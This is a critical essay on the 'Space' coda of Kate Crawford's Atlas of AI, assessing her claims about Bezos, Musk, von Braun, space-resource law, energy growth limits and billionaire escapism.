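# Kate Crawford on billionaire space projects: the coda to Atlas of AI

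## What the coda says and how it closes the book

Kate Crawford is an Australian scholar who studies the social and material effects of artificial intelligence. According to the Weizenbaum Institute (2026), she is a professor at the University of Southern California, a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York and a visiting chair at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. The institute, a research centre in Berlin, invited her for August 2026 to work on a new book. According to her website, she also co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. She and the artist Vladan Joler made *Calculating Empires*, a work on technology and power since 1500, which won a Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. Her best-known book, *Atlas of AI* (Yale University Press, 2021), has been translated into fourteen languages and won the 2022 Sally Hacker Prize of the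 Society for the History of Technology. Its last nine pages are a coda titled "Space", which discusses Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and more briefly SpaceX, the rocket company of Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk.

### AI as an extractive industry

Crawford's thesis is that AI is an extractive industry. She told MIT Technology Review (2021) that treating AI as a purely technical system, as most writing on the subject does, makes it look objective and neutral. She wanted to trace the natural resources, energy and hidden supply-chain labour that go into it, along with the data that companies take from every platform and device. This is why she calls AI "neither artificial nor intelligent". She argues that people make it out of minerals, fuel and work, and that the systems can discern nothing without heavy training on large datasets or rules that people set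 beforehand. The coda depends only on the claim that AI is not artificial.

She uses "extraction" to mean taking minerals, energy, labour or data while others bear the harm. Her model is mining. In the chapter "Earth", she argues that mines have been profitable only because their owners never had to account for the ruined land, the sick miners and the displaced communities, harm that falls on "those living and those not yet born". She also applies the word to the harvesting of personal data and the use of cheap labour, and acknowledges that the mining behind AI is both literal and metaphorical. Her definition is harder to apply in space. A mine on an asteroid would be extraction in the literal sense, but nobody lives on an asteroid, so it is much less clear who would bear the harm.

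Six chapters come before the conclusion. Crawford visits a lithium mine in Nevada in "Earth" and an Amazon warehouse in "Labor". "Data" covers the collections of photographs and text that companies use to train their models. "Classification" is about the labels that AI systems put on people, "Affect" about the disputed claim that software can read emotions from faces, and "State" about armies, police and intelligence agencies. In the conclusion, "Power", Crawford puts little faith in corporate ethics codes and calls for a "renewed politics of refusal", which would start by asking why anyone should use AI in a given place at all. She ends hopefully, writing of commons worth keeping and a planet to repair and share.

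The coda, "Space," is an addition to a finished argument. Crawford outlines every chapter and the conclusion in her introduction but does not mention the coda. It opens abruptly with a rocket countdown, one page after the conclusion's call to share the planet.

### From the Blue Origin video to the escape from limits

The countdown comes from a Blue Origin promotional video. Crawford describes it shot by shot: a Saturn V lifts off, mountaineers reach their summits, a diver swims through a shoal of fish, and Bezos adjusts his headset in a control room. In the voiceover, he offers a choice between moving out into space and "a civilization of stasis", with caps on population and on energy use per person. He closes with a line from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, which Crawford returns to later.

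She then describes the company's near-term plans to build reusable rockets and lunar landers. Bezos eventually wants millions of people living and working in space, with heavy industry off the planet and Earth kept for homes and light industry. He says Earth would be a beautiful place to live and to visit, to which Crawford adds, "presumably for those who can afford to be there". The word "presumably" marks this as her inference. She also reports that Blue Origin hoped to be shuttling astronauts and cargo to the Moon by 2024. It had not taken any astronauts there by then. The crew of NASA's Artemis II, who flew past the Moon in April 2026, were the first people to do so in 50 years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

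Crawford gives Musk one paragraph, which also covers Planetary Resources, an asteroid-mining venture in which Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt invested. She lists his intention to colonize Mars within a hundred years, his remark that the first astronauts must be prepared to die, his proposal to make Mars habitable by exploding nuclear weapons at its poles, the SpaceX T-shirt with the words "NUKE MARS", and the Tesla car that he launched into orbit around the Sun. She mentions SpaceX only once after that, for lobbying alongside Blue Origin for a 2015 law, and doesn't explain what the company builds or how it earns its money. Her focus on Bezos made some sense in 2021, when she could call him the wealthiest man on the planet. (By April 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez was counting both him and Musk among the world's three richest.) But Crawford generalizes freely about "tech billionaires", and most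 of her evidence about what they want from space comes from things Bezos said.

Crawford writes that researchers estimate the Tesla will stay in space for millions of years "until it finally crashes back to Earth". Her note cites *The random walk of cars and their collision probabilities with planets* (Rein, Tamayo and Vokrouhlický, 2018), in which a crash into Earth is only one of several outcomes. The car's orbit crosses Earth's, so the two pass close to each other about every thirty years, and each encounter slightly changes the car's path. Within a century, tiny differences in starting speed lead to quite different orbits, and nobody can compute a single reliable path beyond a few centuries. The three astronomers therefore simulated 240 versions of the orbit over 15 million years, changing the initial velocity each time by around one part in a million. The car hit Earth in about 22 per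 cent of the runs, Venus in 12 per cent and the Sun in another 12 per cent. In roughly half of them it hit nothing.

So Crawford is right about the millions of years but wrong about the ending. Even among the runs that ended in a collision, slightly fewer than half ended on Earth. Her argument doesn't depend on this. Her claim that the launch was "arguably" the most expensive public relations exercise in history is weaker, because the car, as Rein and colleagues note, served as a mass simulator, a dummy load for a rocket's test flight. SpaceX would have needed to put some weight on that rocket anyway.

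She moves from Musk to Gerard K. O'Neill, whose 1970s designs for space colonies Bezos's plan draws on. She introduces him as a "physicist and science fiction novelist" and his book *The High Frontier* as a "fantasy". O'Neill was a physicist who taught at Princeton, but calling him a novelist looks like a mistake. *The High Frontier* is a non-fiction proposal with some imagined scenes of colony life, and Crawford's notes to the coda cite no novel by him. Even if the proposal is hopeless, the label is objectionable because it invites readers to dismiss the plan before they learn anything about its engineering or cost. O'Neill clearly influenced Bezos. The Space Review, discussing Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, traces that influence back to Bezos's time as a high school student in Florida in the early 1980s.

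Crawford then contrasts the 1967 Outer Space Treaty with the 2015 American law that lets companies keep what they mine from asteroids. She interprets the billionaires' space projects as expressions of a wish to escape, along with life-extension diets and uploading brains to the cloud.

### Von Braun and the V-2

The coda then shifts from essay to travel story. Crawford is "back in the van" that took her to the lithium mine in "Earth", driving south from Albuquerque to the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. She goes there because of the line Bezos quoted in the video, which von Braun said after the Moon landing: "I have learned to use the word impossible with great caution." Bezos hopes his audience will take the same attitude to their own lives, and Crawford wants the reader to know that the attitude was von Braun's.

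Von Braun had been technical director of Nazi Germany's missile programme and helped to design the V-2 rocket, which Germany fired at the Allies across Europe. Crawford leaves out that he was also an S.S. major, a detail from The New Yorker's *Elon Musk and the Failure of Our Imagination in Space*. She writes that he "defected" to the United States after the war, an odd word for someone the American government recruited. There he experimented with confiscated V-2s. In October 1946 one flew straight up from White Sands and became the first rocket to carry a camera into space. Crawford says von Braun led the mission. The camera took a picture every 1.5 seconds, and the rocket reached 65 miles before crashing in the desert. The film survived in a steel cassette, and Crawford reprints a frame that shows a grainy curve of the Earth.

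Crawford then writes that von Braun admitted using slave labour from concentration camps to build Germany's V-2 rockets, and that more people died in the camps making them than died when the rockets landed. Some consider him a war criminal, and in a note she cites a book by the journalist Wayne Biddle. Most people remember von Braun for his later career at NASA, where he headed the Marshall Space Flight Center and was instrumental in designing the Saturn V, the rocket in the opening shot of Bezos's video. Crawford comments caustically that, "washed clean of history, Bezos has found his hero".

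The V-2 is extraction in Crawford's sense at its most brutal, since prisoners died building a machine whose prestige went to other people. Throughout the book, she accuses AI companies of showing the product and hiding the labour. Bezos does the same on a small scale when he borrows the V-2's prestige and leaves out the prisoners. That seems fair as a criticism of an advertisement.

The history of the V-2 is not evidence of how Blue Origin treats its workers, whether its plans are sound or who would pay for them. Nor does one quoted line show that von Braun is Bezos's hero. NASA put von Braun in charge of a space centre, so the link to him counts at least as much against the public space programme, which Crawford elsewhere in the coda treats as something that billionaires exploit. Places Journal's *Surface to Unlimited* describes how Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, spent Guggenheim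 money in the 1930s on test launches in the same desert, at a sheep ranch near Roswell. Because private wealth paid for those launches, and they took place on a ranch, they are a closer precedent for Blue Origin than the V-2 works, and a far less damning one.

### The visit to West Texas

Beyond El Paso, Crawford reaches what she calls "Bezos country". Bezos bought a ranch there in 2004, part of some three hundred thousand acres he owns in the area. She writes that Texas Rangers and Apaches fought one of their final battles just west of the site in 1881, and that a cattleman who had ridden for the Confederacy created the ranch nine years later.

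A bright blue gate blocks the private road to the launch facility, with notices about video surveillance and a guard station covered in cameras, so she views the site from the side of the highway. She sees clusters of sheds, workers driving home at the end of the day, and a circular landing pad with the company's feather logo. The site looks "provisional and makeshift" to her, and she calls it "a hedge against Earth". She takes a photograph and sets off for the town of Marfa. Two matching black Chevrolet pickups then begin to tailgate her. She pulls over, they do the same, and nobody moves. The book ends after she slowly drives on and the pickups follow her to the edge of the darkening valley.

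This is effective writing, but very little of it is argument. At the lithium mine, Crawford could show the reader ponds of brine that would supply a raw material for batteries. In West Texas, Blue Origin is not mining anything, and by her own account the sheds and the pad are "all there is to see". She reports no interview with anyone at the site. She does not say who was driving the pickups, and a company that tests rockets has ordinary reasons for watching strangers. The Apaches and the Confederate were there long before Bezos, and mentioning them adds a mood of conquest to pages that follow her comparison of the tech elite to settler colonists. She does document that one man owns an enormous piece of land and that the public has to watch his rocket programme from the road.

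The scene also dated quickly. Crawford describes a base preparing for its first human flight, but by 21 July 2021, a few months after the book came out, Bezos had made his own trip and Fortune had published a story on the memes it inspired.

### How reviewers took it

Most reviewers mentioned the coda only briefly or not at all. Kate Crawford's website has nineteen endorsements of the book from newspapers, journals and fellow scholars, and none mentions the coda. Leonardo's review of *Atlas of AI* lists "Space" among the chapters without discussing it. David Zvi Kalman, in AI and Faith's *Review of Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI*, treats the chapter on the state as the last one. He found that her mix of ethics and reporting "occasionally feels stilted", a criticism that would fit the West Texas pages well, though he doesn't mention them.

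In *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, Jansen and Pooley devote a sentence to the coda, on the "astronautical illusions of digital billionaires". They also describe Crawford's journey as "ending under personal surveillance" outside the launch site. Most readers will probably interpret the pickups as surveillance, but that goes slightly further than what she reports.

Ben Evans, a legal researcher who reviewed the book for SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, was warmer and called the coda "a refreshing exposition on the private space race". He noticed its focus on Bezos but described Bezos's ventures as inspired by von Braun, whereas Crawford names O'Neill as an inspiration and cites only a single von Braun quotation in a video. That an approving and attentive reader made this mistake suggests the coda links Bezos to von Braun more strongly than its evidence supports.

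Amateur reviewers disagreed about whether the book needed more of the coda or less. A blogger at Turn and Work, in a post titled *Atlas of AI*, praised the book but felt that Crawford "was building toward something that never came", and wished that she had expanded the conclusion and the coda. On LibraryThing's *Atlas of AI* page, a reader complained that space travel and rocket scientists, among other things, dilute a book supposedly about AI. The review is bad-tempered and dismisses a good deal that does bear on AI, but the reader has a point about the coda, because Crawford mentions AI in only one sentence in the main text of its nine pages.

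## Growth without limits and the ownership of space

### Bezos's argument about stasis

The Blue Origin video only sketches Bezos's reasoning. He gives more of it in a talk that Crawford cites as "Going to Space to Benefit Earth". He delivered it in Washington on 9 May 2019 while unveiling a lunar lander, according to O'Reilly's *The Purpose of Going into Space*, and Fast Company has published the half about energy. The argument runs roughly like this:

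- Human energy use grows by about 3 per cent a year and has done so for centuries.
- Earth can support that growth for only a few centuries more.
- If growth stops, people will face rationing, and their grandchildren will live worse than they do.
- The solar system has far more energy and material than Earth.
- So heavy industry, and in time a great many people, should move into space.

Bezos illustrates 3 per cent annual growth with solar cells, saying that cells covering Nevada could power the world today, but that in "just a couple hundred years" they would have to cover the entire surface of the Earth. (In 2016 he said "less than 500 years", according to Cascade PBS (2020).) The newer figure is about right on his assumptions. Earth's surface is about 1,800 times the size of Nevada, and anything that grows by 3 per cent a year grows 1,800-fold in about 250 years.

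Bezos also argues that efficiency won't stop energy use from growing. Two centuries ago, people had to work 84 hours to buy an hour of artificial light, and now they need to work only 1.5 seconds. Flying one person across the United States took 109 gallons of fuel half a century ago and takes 24 today. Energy use still rose, because people bought more light and more flights as prices fell. Bezos concludes that the 3 per cent growth in energy use already includes the efficiency gains.

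The premise about stasis is much weaker. Franklin Foer's 2019 Atlantic profile of Bezos, which REDEF reposted as *Jeff Bezos's Master Plan*, quotes him as saying that the danger "is not necessarily extinction" but an end to growth. A world that holds its energy use steady does not get poorer every year. Lives get worse only if population or demand keeps rising against a fixed supply, as Bezos assumes it will. Economic growth also doesn't always need more energy. The United States used about as much energy in 2023 as in 2000, while its economy grew by more than half. Some of the energy savings came from factories moving abroad, and world energy use is still rising, so the US example doesn't prove that the whole world could do the same.

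In high school, Bezos made a more careful claim, writing that space is the only way to go "if the world economy and population are to keep expanding". This is more or less true, but it leaves open whether they should keep expanding.

### How much time space would buy

Growth reaches a limit after ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate) years. At 3 per cent a year, use doubles about every 23 years. The world now uses roughly 20 terawatts, and Bezos puts consumption in rich countries at 10,000 watts per person. The results below are rounded.

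| Level of energy use | Terawatts | Years at 3% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive uses 10,000 watts | 80 | 47 | 140 |
| A trillion people use 10,000 watts each | 10,000 | 210 | 625 |
| All the sunlight that strikes Earth | 174,000 | 310 | 910 |
| The Sun's whole output | 383 trillion | 1,030 | 3,070 |

Bezos is right that energy use cannot keep growing at 3 per cent a year on Earth. "Running out of energy" (*Physics Today*, 2020) objects that energy is conserved and so never runs out, and it is more hopeful than he is about new ways of producing it. New sources would not help for long, though, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If nuclear or fusion plants gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much as it does now and would be something like 50°C hotter. At 3 per cent growth,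 that would happen in less than 300 years.

But space has a limit too. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, Bezos says that out in the solar system "for all practical purposes, we'd have unlimited resources". At the growth rate he uses himself, those resources would last about 700 years longer than Earth's, and only if people captured all of the Sun's light. A second star like the Sun would add 23 years. Bezos offers space as the alternative to stasis, but at best it would delay stasis. Seven centuries is a long delay, though, and failing in the year 3050 is not enough reason to dismiss a plan.

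The top row of the table matters more for people alive now. Freezing energy use at today's level would be cruel to those who have little of it, and Crawford doesn't address this. Bringing everyone up to rich-country consumption would take about four times the present supply or, by Bezos's measure, solar cells covering four Nevadas. That would be a huge building project, but it could be done on Earth, so the case for leaving depends on growth beyond that point.

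Bezos hopes for a trillion people in the solar system, who he says would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. If each person used as much energy as people in rich countries do today, the total would be 10,000 terawatts, a level that energy use growing at 3 per cent a year would reach in 210 years. After that, either energy use per person would keep rising or the trillion people would enter a stasis of their own.

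### O'Neill and *The Limits to Growth*

Bezos took the plan from O'Neill, who set out designs for vast rotating habitats in Physics Today in 1974 and then wrote *The High Frontier* (1976) for general readers. O'Neill imagined miles-long cylinders between Earth and the Moon that would spin to simulate gravity and contain soil, birds and beaches. Crawford says that he left the science and the economics for later. That is unfair, since his published designs included estimates of mass and cost, but she is right that nobody has the technology for permanent settlement.

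O'Neill was reacting to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. He said he read it with "dismay and shock". His concern was partly political. In a 1979 interview with OMNI magazine, quoted by Axios, he predicted that a growing population on Earth would have to accept "a much more regulated life with diminished options".

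Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model, World3, that links population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. In its baseline run, industry grows until good ores become scarce. Mining then takes up more and more capital, leaving too little to replace worn-out factories or supply farms. Industrial output falls, then food production, and population drops before 2100. Crawford quotes the architecture scholar Fred Scharmen's summary of the other runs. Doubling the resources only delays the collapse, and with "unlimited" resources it is even sharper, because pollution soars. When the modellers add pollution controls, food runs out. When they raise farm yields as well, pollution again grows out of control. In the runs that avoid collapse, population and industrial capital stay steady, which is nearly what Bezos means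 by stasis.

The World3 run with unlimited resources is a problem for anyone who wants to mine asteroids. If World3 is right, bringing more metal to Earth's factories would make things worse. Asteroid mining would help only if the factories moved to space too, as O'Neill and Bezos propose. But the collapse in World3 comes this century, and Bezos's energy limit is two or three centuries away, so if the model is right, the colonies will probably come too late.

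Economists attacked this kind of modelling from the start. William Nordhaus titled his 1973 critique of World3's predecessor "Measurement without Data", and a common complaint was that the models had no prices to push people towards substitutes as a material became scarce. Crawford instead criticises the report for failing to foresee how the economy would make poorer deposits worth mining. Her criticism is partly consistent with the economists' point about supply, but she concludes that mining those deposits means more damage to land and water.

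Later tests of the models have not settled the dispute. Crawford's notes cite Graham Turner for the view that the models were too optimistic, but his comparisons are better known for finding that real data followed the baseline run. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in the Journal of Industrial Ecology in 2021, with newer data and four scenarios. The two closest fits were a run with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and a run with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. Both fit better than the baseline, and in both, growth in industry and food stops within a decade or so. Herrington noted that the scenarios diverge mostly after 2020, so a good fit up to then is weak evidence of which one the world is following. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and three colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to match recent data and again got overshoot and collapse,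 with most peaks higher and a few years later. But they kept the model's structure, which the economists had objected to.

### Does moving industry spare the Earth?

Crawford writes that the billionaires want to spread extraction and growth "across the solar system" instead of limiting them. Bezos could accept almost all of that, but he would add that extracting more in space is how to extract less on Earth. In June 2026 he told the VivaTech conference in Paris that Earth could return to its state before the Industrial Revolution while people kept getting richer: "We can actually have both." He also said that lifting material from the Moon takes 28 times less energy per kilogram than lifting it from Earth (Davies and Hajdari, 2026, *Jeff Bezos at VivaTech*).

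This is a serious reply, because extraction in Crawford's sense means that others bear the harm, and an asteroid mine that replaced one in Nevada or the Congo would harm fewer people. She never considers this possibility. But Bezos's plan gives only limited reason to expect such a replacement. He wants lunar ice for rocket propellant and lunar minerals for building things in space, and neither would close a mine on Earth. He also talks of asteroid materials relieving Earth, but only "if space travel gets reliable enough and inexpensive enough" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

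Crawford also complains that the billionaires' vision does not include cutting oil and gas exploration or resource use. Bezos says in the 2019 talk that people must work on both urgent and distant problems, and his list of urgent ones includes poverty, pollution and overfishing but not climate change. Factories in orbit, if they are ever built, will come too late to help much with climate change, so Crawford is right that the plan is no substitute for using less fossil fuel. The plan would hinder that effort only if people used it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuel.

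Her other charge is that workers would end up in the colonies while the rich enjoyed the Earth. The Outline's *One small step for man, one giant leap for billionaires* had already made this charge in 2019, warning that Bezos would "send us all up there to work for him". Bezos gave it some support in 2021, when he predicted that people born in the colonies would visit Earth "the way you would visit, you know, Yellowstone National Park" (The New Daily, 2021), implying that they wouldn't live there. By 2025 he was saying that people would live in space mostly "because they want to" and that robots could do the work on the Moon (Fortune, 2025).

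If robots do the work, the colonies won't need an off-world working class. But someone will still decide who lives on an Earth zoned for homes and light industry. Foer asks who would govern the colonies, who would write their laws and who would be allowed in, and finds no explicit answer from Bezos. Crawford's prediction is speculative, but it addresses questions that Bezos has left open.

### Who owns what a company mines

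Crawford argues that space is legally a commons and that the billionaires assume "whichever empire gets there first" can take it. She relies on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but the two phrases she quotes come from its preamble, and she slightly changes the meaning of one. The preamble recognizes the "common interest of all mankind" in the progress of space exploration, whereas she writes that space itself is that common interest.

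The articles of the Outer Space Treaty would have supported Crawford's argument better. Article I requires any exploration and use of space to be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" and calls such activity "the province of all mankind". Article II makes outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "not subject to national appropriation", whether "by claim of sovereignty" or "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". So no country can own the Moon. But Article I also makes space free for all states to use, and neither article mentions ore that a company has mined and removed.

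Lawyers disagree about whether miners can own the ore they extract in space. Defenders of mining compare it to fish from the high seas, which belong to the crew that catches them even though nobody owns the sea. The United States and the Soviet Union both brought back Moon rocks and treated them as their own. Critics described in Boston Review (2021) argue that a state cannot grant ownership of a resource without first claiming sovereignty over the place it came from.

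Congress sided with the miners in 2015 by passing the U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act. The act allows Americans engaged in commercial recovery of an asteroid or space resource to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" what they obtain, subject to applicable law, including the country's international obligations. Another section disclaims U.S. sovereignty over any celestial body. Supporters welcomed the legal clarity, including Abbott and Ranieri (2015) in *Why You Can Now Legally Mine an Asteroid*.

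Crawford describes the Act as extending companies' exemption from federal regulation until 2023, "allowing them to own" whatever they mine from asteroids. This conflates two separate provisions. The law has four titles, as the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) set out at the time. The 2023 date is in Title I and concerns the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. The right to own resources is in Title IV, does not depend on the exemption and has no end date.

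The exemption is also narrower than Crawford's phrase "federal regulation" implies. Congress created it in 2004 as a "learning period" in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could write few rules to protect passengers. The agency still licenses launches, sets requirements for crews and makes companies warn passengers of the risks in writing. It can also restrict a design that has already caused a serious injury. The exemption has lasted longer than Crawford expected because Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). The FAA said in 2023 that it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework, but in 2025 an industry committee saw no "urgent need" for one.

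The ownership right was still in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* in April 2026. A 2020 order by President Trump, printed near it, states that the United States does not view space as "a global commons". The order also rejects the Moon Agreement, a later treaty with stricter terms on resources, which only 17 of the 95 members of the UN's space committee had ratified. Crawford says the 2015 Act undercuts the idea of space as a commons. The 2020 order is stronger evidence for her point because it denies the idea outright.

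Crawford's claim that Blue Origin and SpaceX lobbied for the Act is plausible, but the note on that sentence cites only the Act. Her next note cites an article on the top lobbying victories of 2015. Both companies sold or hoped to sell launches, so Title I mattered to them directly. The company with the clearest interest in the mining clause was Planetary Resources, an asteroid venture she mentions three pages earlier but does not connect with the law. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Planetary Resources, Inc* lists the Act among the bills in the company's lobbying filings, along with two earlier bills on space resources.

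Planetary Resources never mined anything. It ran short of money, and a blockchain company bought it in 2018. The largest sample anyone has brought back from an asteroid is about 120 grams of dust and rock, which a NASA probe delivered in 2023 at a cost of more than $1 billion. That mission was for science, not a test of mining, but it gives some idea of how far the industry is from needing its property rights.

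### The charge of colonialism

Crawford writes that the tech elite's language "often echoes settler colonialism", with its aim of displacing Earth's population and capturing territory for minerals. One objection is that nobody lives on the Moon or the asteroids. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, a severe critic of space expansion, has called it "colonialism without imperialism and without guilt" because there are no indigenous people to conquer. The displacement Crawford describes also differs from that caused by settlers in America, who pushed other people off the land they wanted. Bezos's settlers would themselves leave inhabited land for places that are empty or that they have built.

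The best reply to Deudney is Alina Utrata's *Engineering Territory* (2023), a study of Silicon Valley's plans for space and other new settlements. She argues that before colonists could steal land, they had to turn it into territory, meaning plots that someone could own and rule, although the people living there often did not think of it as property. Would-be space colonists have to do the same to space before they can claim any of it, so "the empty frontier must be invented".

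Utrata's comparison is more exact than Crawford's. Utrata regards Musk's plan for a self-sufficient Mars as settler colonialism, but she compares Bezos's habitats, which would stay tied to Earth, to the British East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India. Crawford writes mostly about Bezos, but on this view her label fits Musk.

Still, similar reasoning need not lead to similar harm. Colonial talk of empty land was monstrous because it hid the people living there, but nobody lives on an asteroid. Utrata's answer to this concerns people on Earth. In her earlier essay for Boston Review, she notes that satellites brighten the night sky for astronomers and for indigenous communities who navigate by the stars. She also describes Boca Chica in Texas, where SpaceX built a launch site and offered to buy out residents at prices many of them thought unfair. This is displacement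 in the ordinary sense, and it has already happened. Crawford drove to a launch site in the same state and could have told a similar story.

Bezos's choice of park, Yellowstone, also helps Crawford's case. In the 1870s and 1880s the American authorities kept Native people out of Yellowstone, where they had lived and hunted, and visitors came to see it as untouched wilderness. In 1982, according to a local newspaper that Foer cites, the eighteen-year-old Bezos wanted "to get all people off the Earth" and turn it into a huge national park. He now expects people to go on living on Earth, so "displace" is too strong for his present plan, though it was accurate for the earlier one.

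## Escape from Earth, bodies and regulation

In one paragraph of the coda, Crawford writes that space has come to symbolize "an escape from the limits of Earth, bodies, and regulation". She says many of the Silicon Valley elite are invested in "the vision of abandoning the planet". She groups this vision with life-extension diets, transfusions of teenagers' blood, vitamins for immortality and uploading brains to the cloud, and sees all of it as rooted in fear of dying, of everyone dying, and of time running out. Three pages later, she calls Blue Origin's launch site "a hedge against Earth".

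Crawford words some of this cautiously. She writes that the visions "seem" driven by fear, and her claim that space symbolizes escape is about what the projects mean, not whether anyone plans to leave Earth. But she gives no evidence for the motive. Her only note to the paragraph quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic on the link between immortality and automation, and the quotation is not about space.

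### Would the rich leave?

Crawford gives two incompatible accounts of who would leave Earth. In her description of Bezos's plan, the rich keep Earth and other people work in the colonies. Four pages later, the rich are abandoning the planet. A "hedge" is different from both. An investor who hedges keeps the main holding and buys something else that will pay out if it fails, so someone with a hedge against Earth means to stay here unless things go badly wrong.

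Bezos denies wanting to escape from Earth. At the start of the 2019 talk that Crawford cites for his plans, he rejects what he calls the common "plan B" argument, in which the Earth gets destroyed and people want to be somewhere else. "It's unmotivating and doesn't work for me," he says in the version that O'Reilly publishes. Later in the talk, according to Gizmodo, he said, "There is no Plan B." He has been consistent about this. Fortune (2016) quotes him calling Earth the best planet and promising to protect it "by going out into space", and in The News International's *Jeff Bezos says Moon colonies could save Earth* (2026), he still calls moving polluting industry off Earth "our dream". Crawford doesn't have to believe him, since the owner of a rocket company has every reason to say that rockets will save the Earth. But she should have told her readers that he denies it in a source she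 uses.

Bezos gave evidence both for and against Crawford's case in a May 2018 interview with Alan Boyle of the news site GeekWire. He said "We will have to leave this planet", but added that leaving would make the planet better, that people would "come and go", and that those who wanted to stay would stay. He prefers colonies near Earth to a city on Mars partly because a planet's surface is hard to get back from, and he thinks very few people will want to abandon Earth altogether, "for a long time anyway".

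Musk is a better example of someone who wants to leave. In 2018 he talked of moving to Mars himself, Axios reports in *Elon Musk: There's a 70% chance that I personally go to Mars*. He thought a flight might come within seven years (nobody had gone by December 2026) and that a ticket might cost a couple of hundred thousand dollars. He answered the objection that Mars would be an escape hatch for the rich by saying that settlers would be much more likely to die there than on Earth, would work non-stop to build the base, and might never get back. *‘A bunch of people will probably die’* (Kilander, 2021) reports that he gave the same answer three years later and added that only volunteers would go. He was speaking at the launch of a $100 million prize, paid for by his foundation, for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The prize suggests that he has not given up on Earth, though the sum is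 small compared with what SpaceX spends on rockets.

This is a convincing reply to the charge that Mars is a refuge, but it also damages Crawford's account of the motive. She quotes Musk's warning that the first astronauts must "be prepared to die" three pages before she diagnoses a fear of death, and doesn't notice the conflict. She could say that Musk fears humanity's death more than his own, or that he expects other people to take the early risks.

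Rich people who want a refuge tend to choose something cheaper than space. In a 2018 essay, "Survival of the Richest", which he later expanded into a book, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff described meeting five wealthy men who had hired him to talk about the future of technology. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change, and how to keep control of their armed guards after society collapsed. Rushkoff groups their plans with Musk's plan to colonise Mars, the reversal of ageing and the uploading of minds, which is nearly the same list Crawford gave three years later. Unlike Crawford, he has testimony from people who say they want to get away. But the men are anonymous, and they asked him about bunkers rather than space travel.

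*The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a 2021 Current Affairs article by the philosopher Émile Torres, cites LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's estimate that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have bought some "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker. If that is even roughly right, the wish to escape is common among them, and most who have it plan to take refuge on Earth.

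### Escaping limits instead of a place

Crawford's interpretation is more convincing if the billionaires want to escape limits and don't much care where they live. The contradiction then disappears, because a man can stay on Earth and still want to get past a cap on energy use. Bezos would hardly object to this description, since he publicly argues for getting past Earth's limits to avoid stasis. Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion at Wesleyan University, is as hostile to the private space race as Crawford is, but in *Who owns the heavens?*, Rubenstein (2023) credits Bezos with "the most honest answer" to the question of why anyone should go to space. She paraphrases his answer as saying that people could survive without space, but they couldn't go on living like this.

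The evidence about regulation is mixed. Besides the lobbying over space law, Crawford could have quoted SpaceX's 2020 terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet service, which called Mars "a free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority. The clause has little legal force, since the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, but somebody at SpaceX evidently liked the idea of a Mars outside their authority.

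Bezos's plan implies more regulation on Earth. He told Boyle that there would be "some restrictions here", and probably only a government stronger than any that exists could enforce zoning for a whole planet. Colonists would live under rules too, and only the owner of the air supply might escape them. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that people who depend on someone else's machines for their oxygen are unusually easy to tyrannize.

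The two founders differ on escaping the limits of the body. In September 2021, after *Atlas of AI* came out, MIT Technology Review reported that people briefed by Altos Labs, a company that works on rejuvenating cells, had heard that Bezos was an investor, which would fit Crawford's account. Musk told Insider in 2022 that people should not try to live for a very long time, because most of them never change their minds and society would stagnate. Crawford also calls Blue Origin's advertising a summons to become the Übermensch. The word fits poorly, because Nietzsche's Zarathustra introduces the Übermensch by begging his listeners to stay faithful to the earth and distrust anyone who offers them otherworldly hopes.

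Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, fits Crawford's description better than any other billionaire, but the coda does not mention him. In his 2009 essay "The Education of a Libertarian", he opposes "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual" and says that libertarians must find "an escape from politics in all its forms". He suggests looking in outer space, in cyberspace and in settlements at sea. His venture fund invested in SpaceX in 2008. In 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a political alternative, having concluded that the American government and its AI would follow the settlers there.

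Crawford was describing a real desire to escape Earth, bodies and regulation. But she was wrong to attribute it to the tech elite in general and to illustrate it mostly with Bezos, who shares much less of it than Thiel does.

### Fear and the case for a second settlement

Even if fear drives these plans, they aren't necessarily bad. People buy smoke alarms because they are afraid of dying, but that fear doesn't determine whether the alarms work. Motives matter when a founder asks the public to trust him, for instance about who will benefit. Whether people should settle other worlds is a separate question, and Crawford doesn't discuss the main argument for doing so, which is that it would make extinction less likely.

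Musk made this argument in a 2016 talk, saying that some disaster will eventually kill everyone if people stay on Earth forever, but that a self-sustaining city on another planet would survive. How much protection the city would give depends on whether the same disaster could reach both planets. Suppose Earth and Mars each have a 10 per cent chance of losing everyone over some period. If the dangers are independent, the chance of losing everyone on both planets is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from disasters that would kill everyone on both planets, the chance is about 8 per cent.

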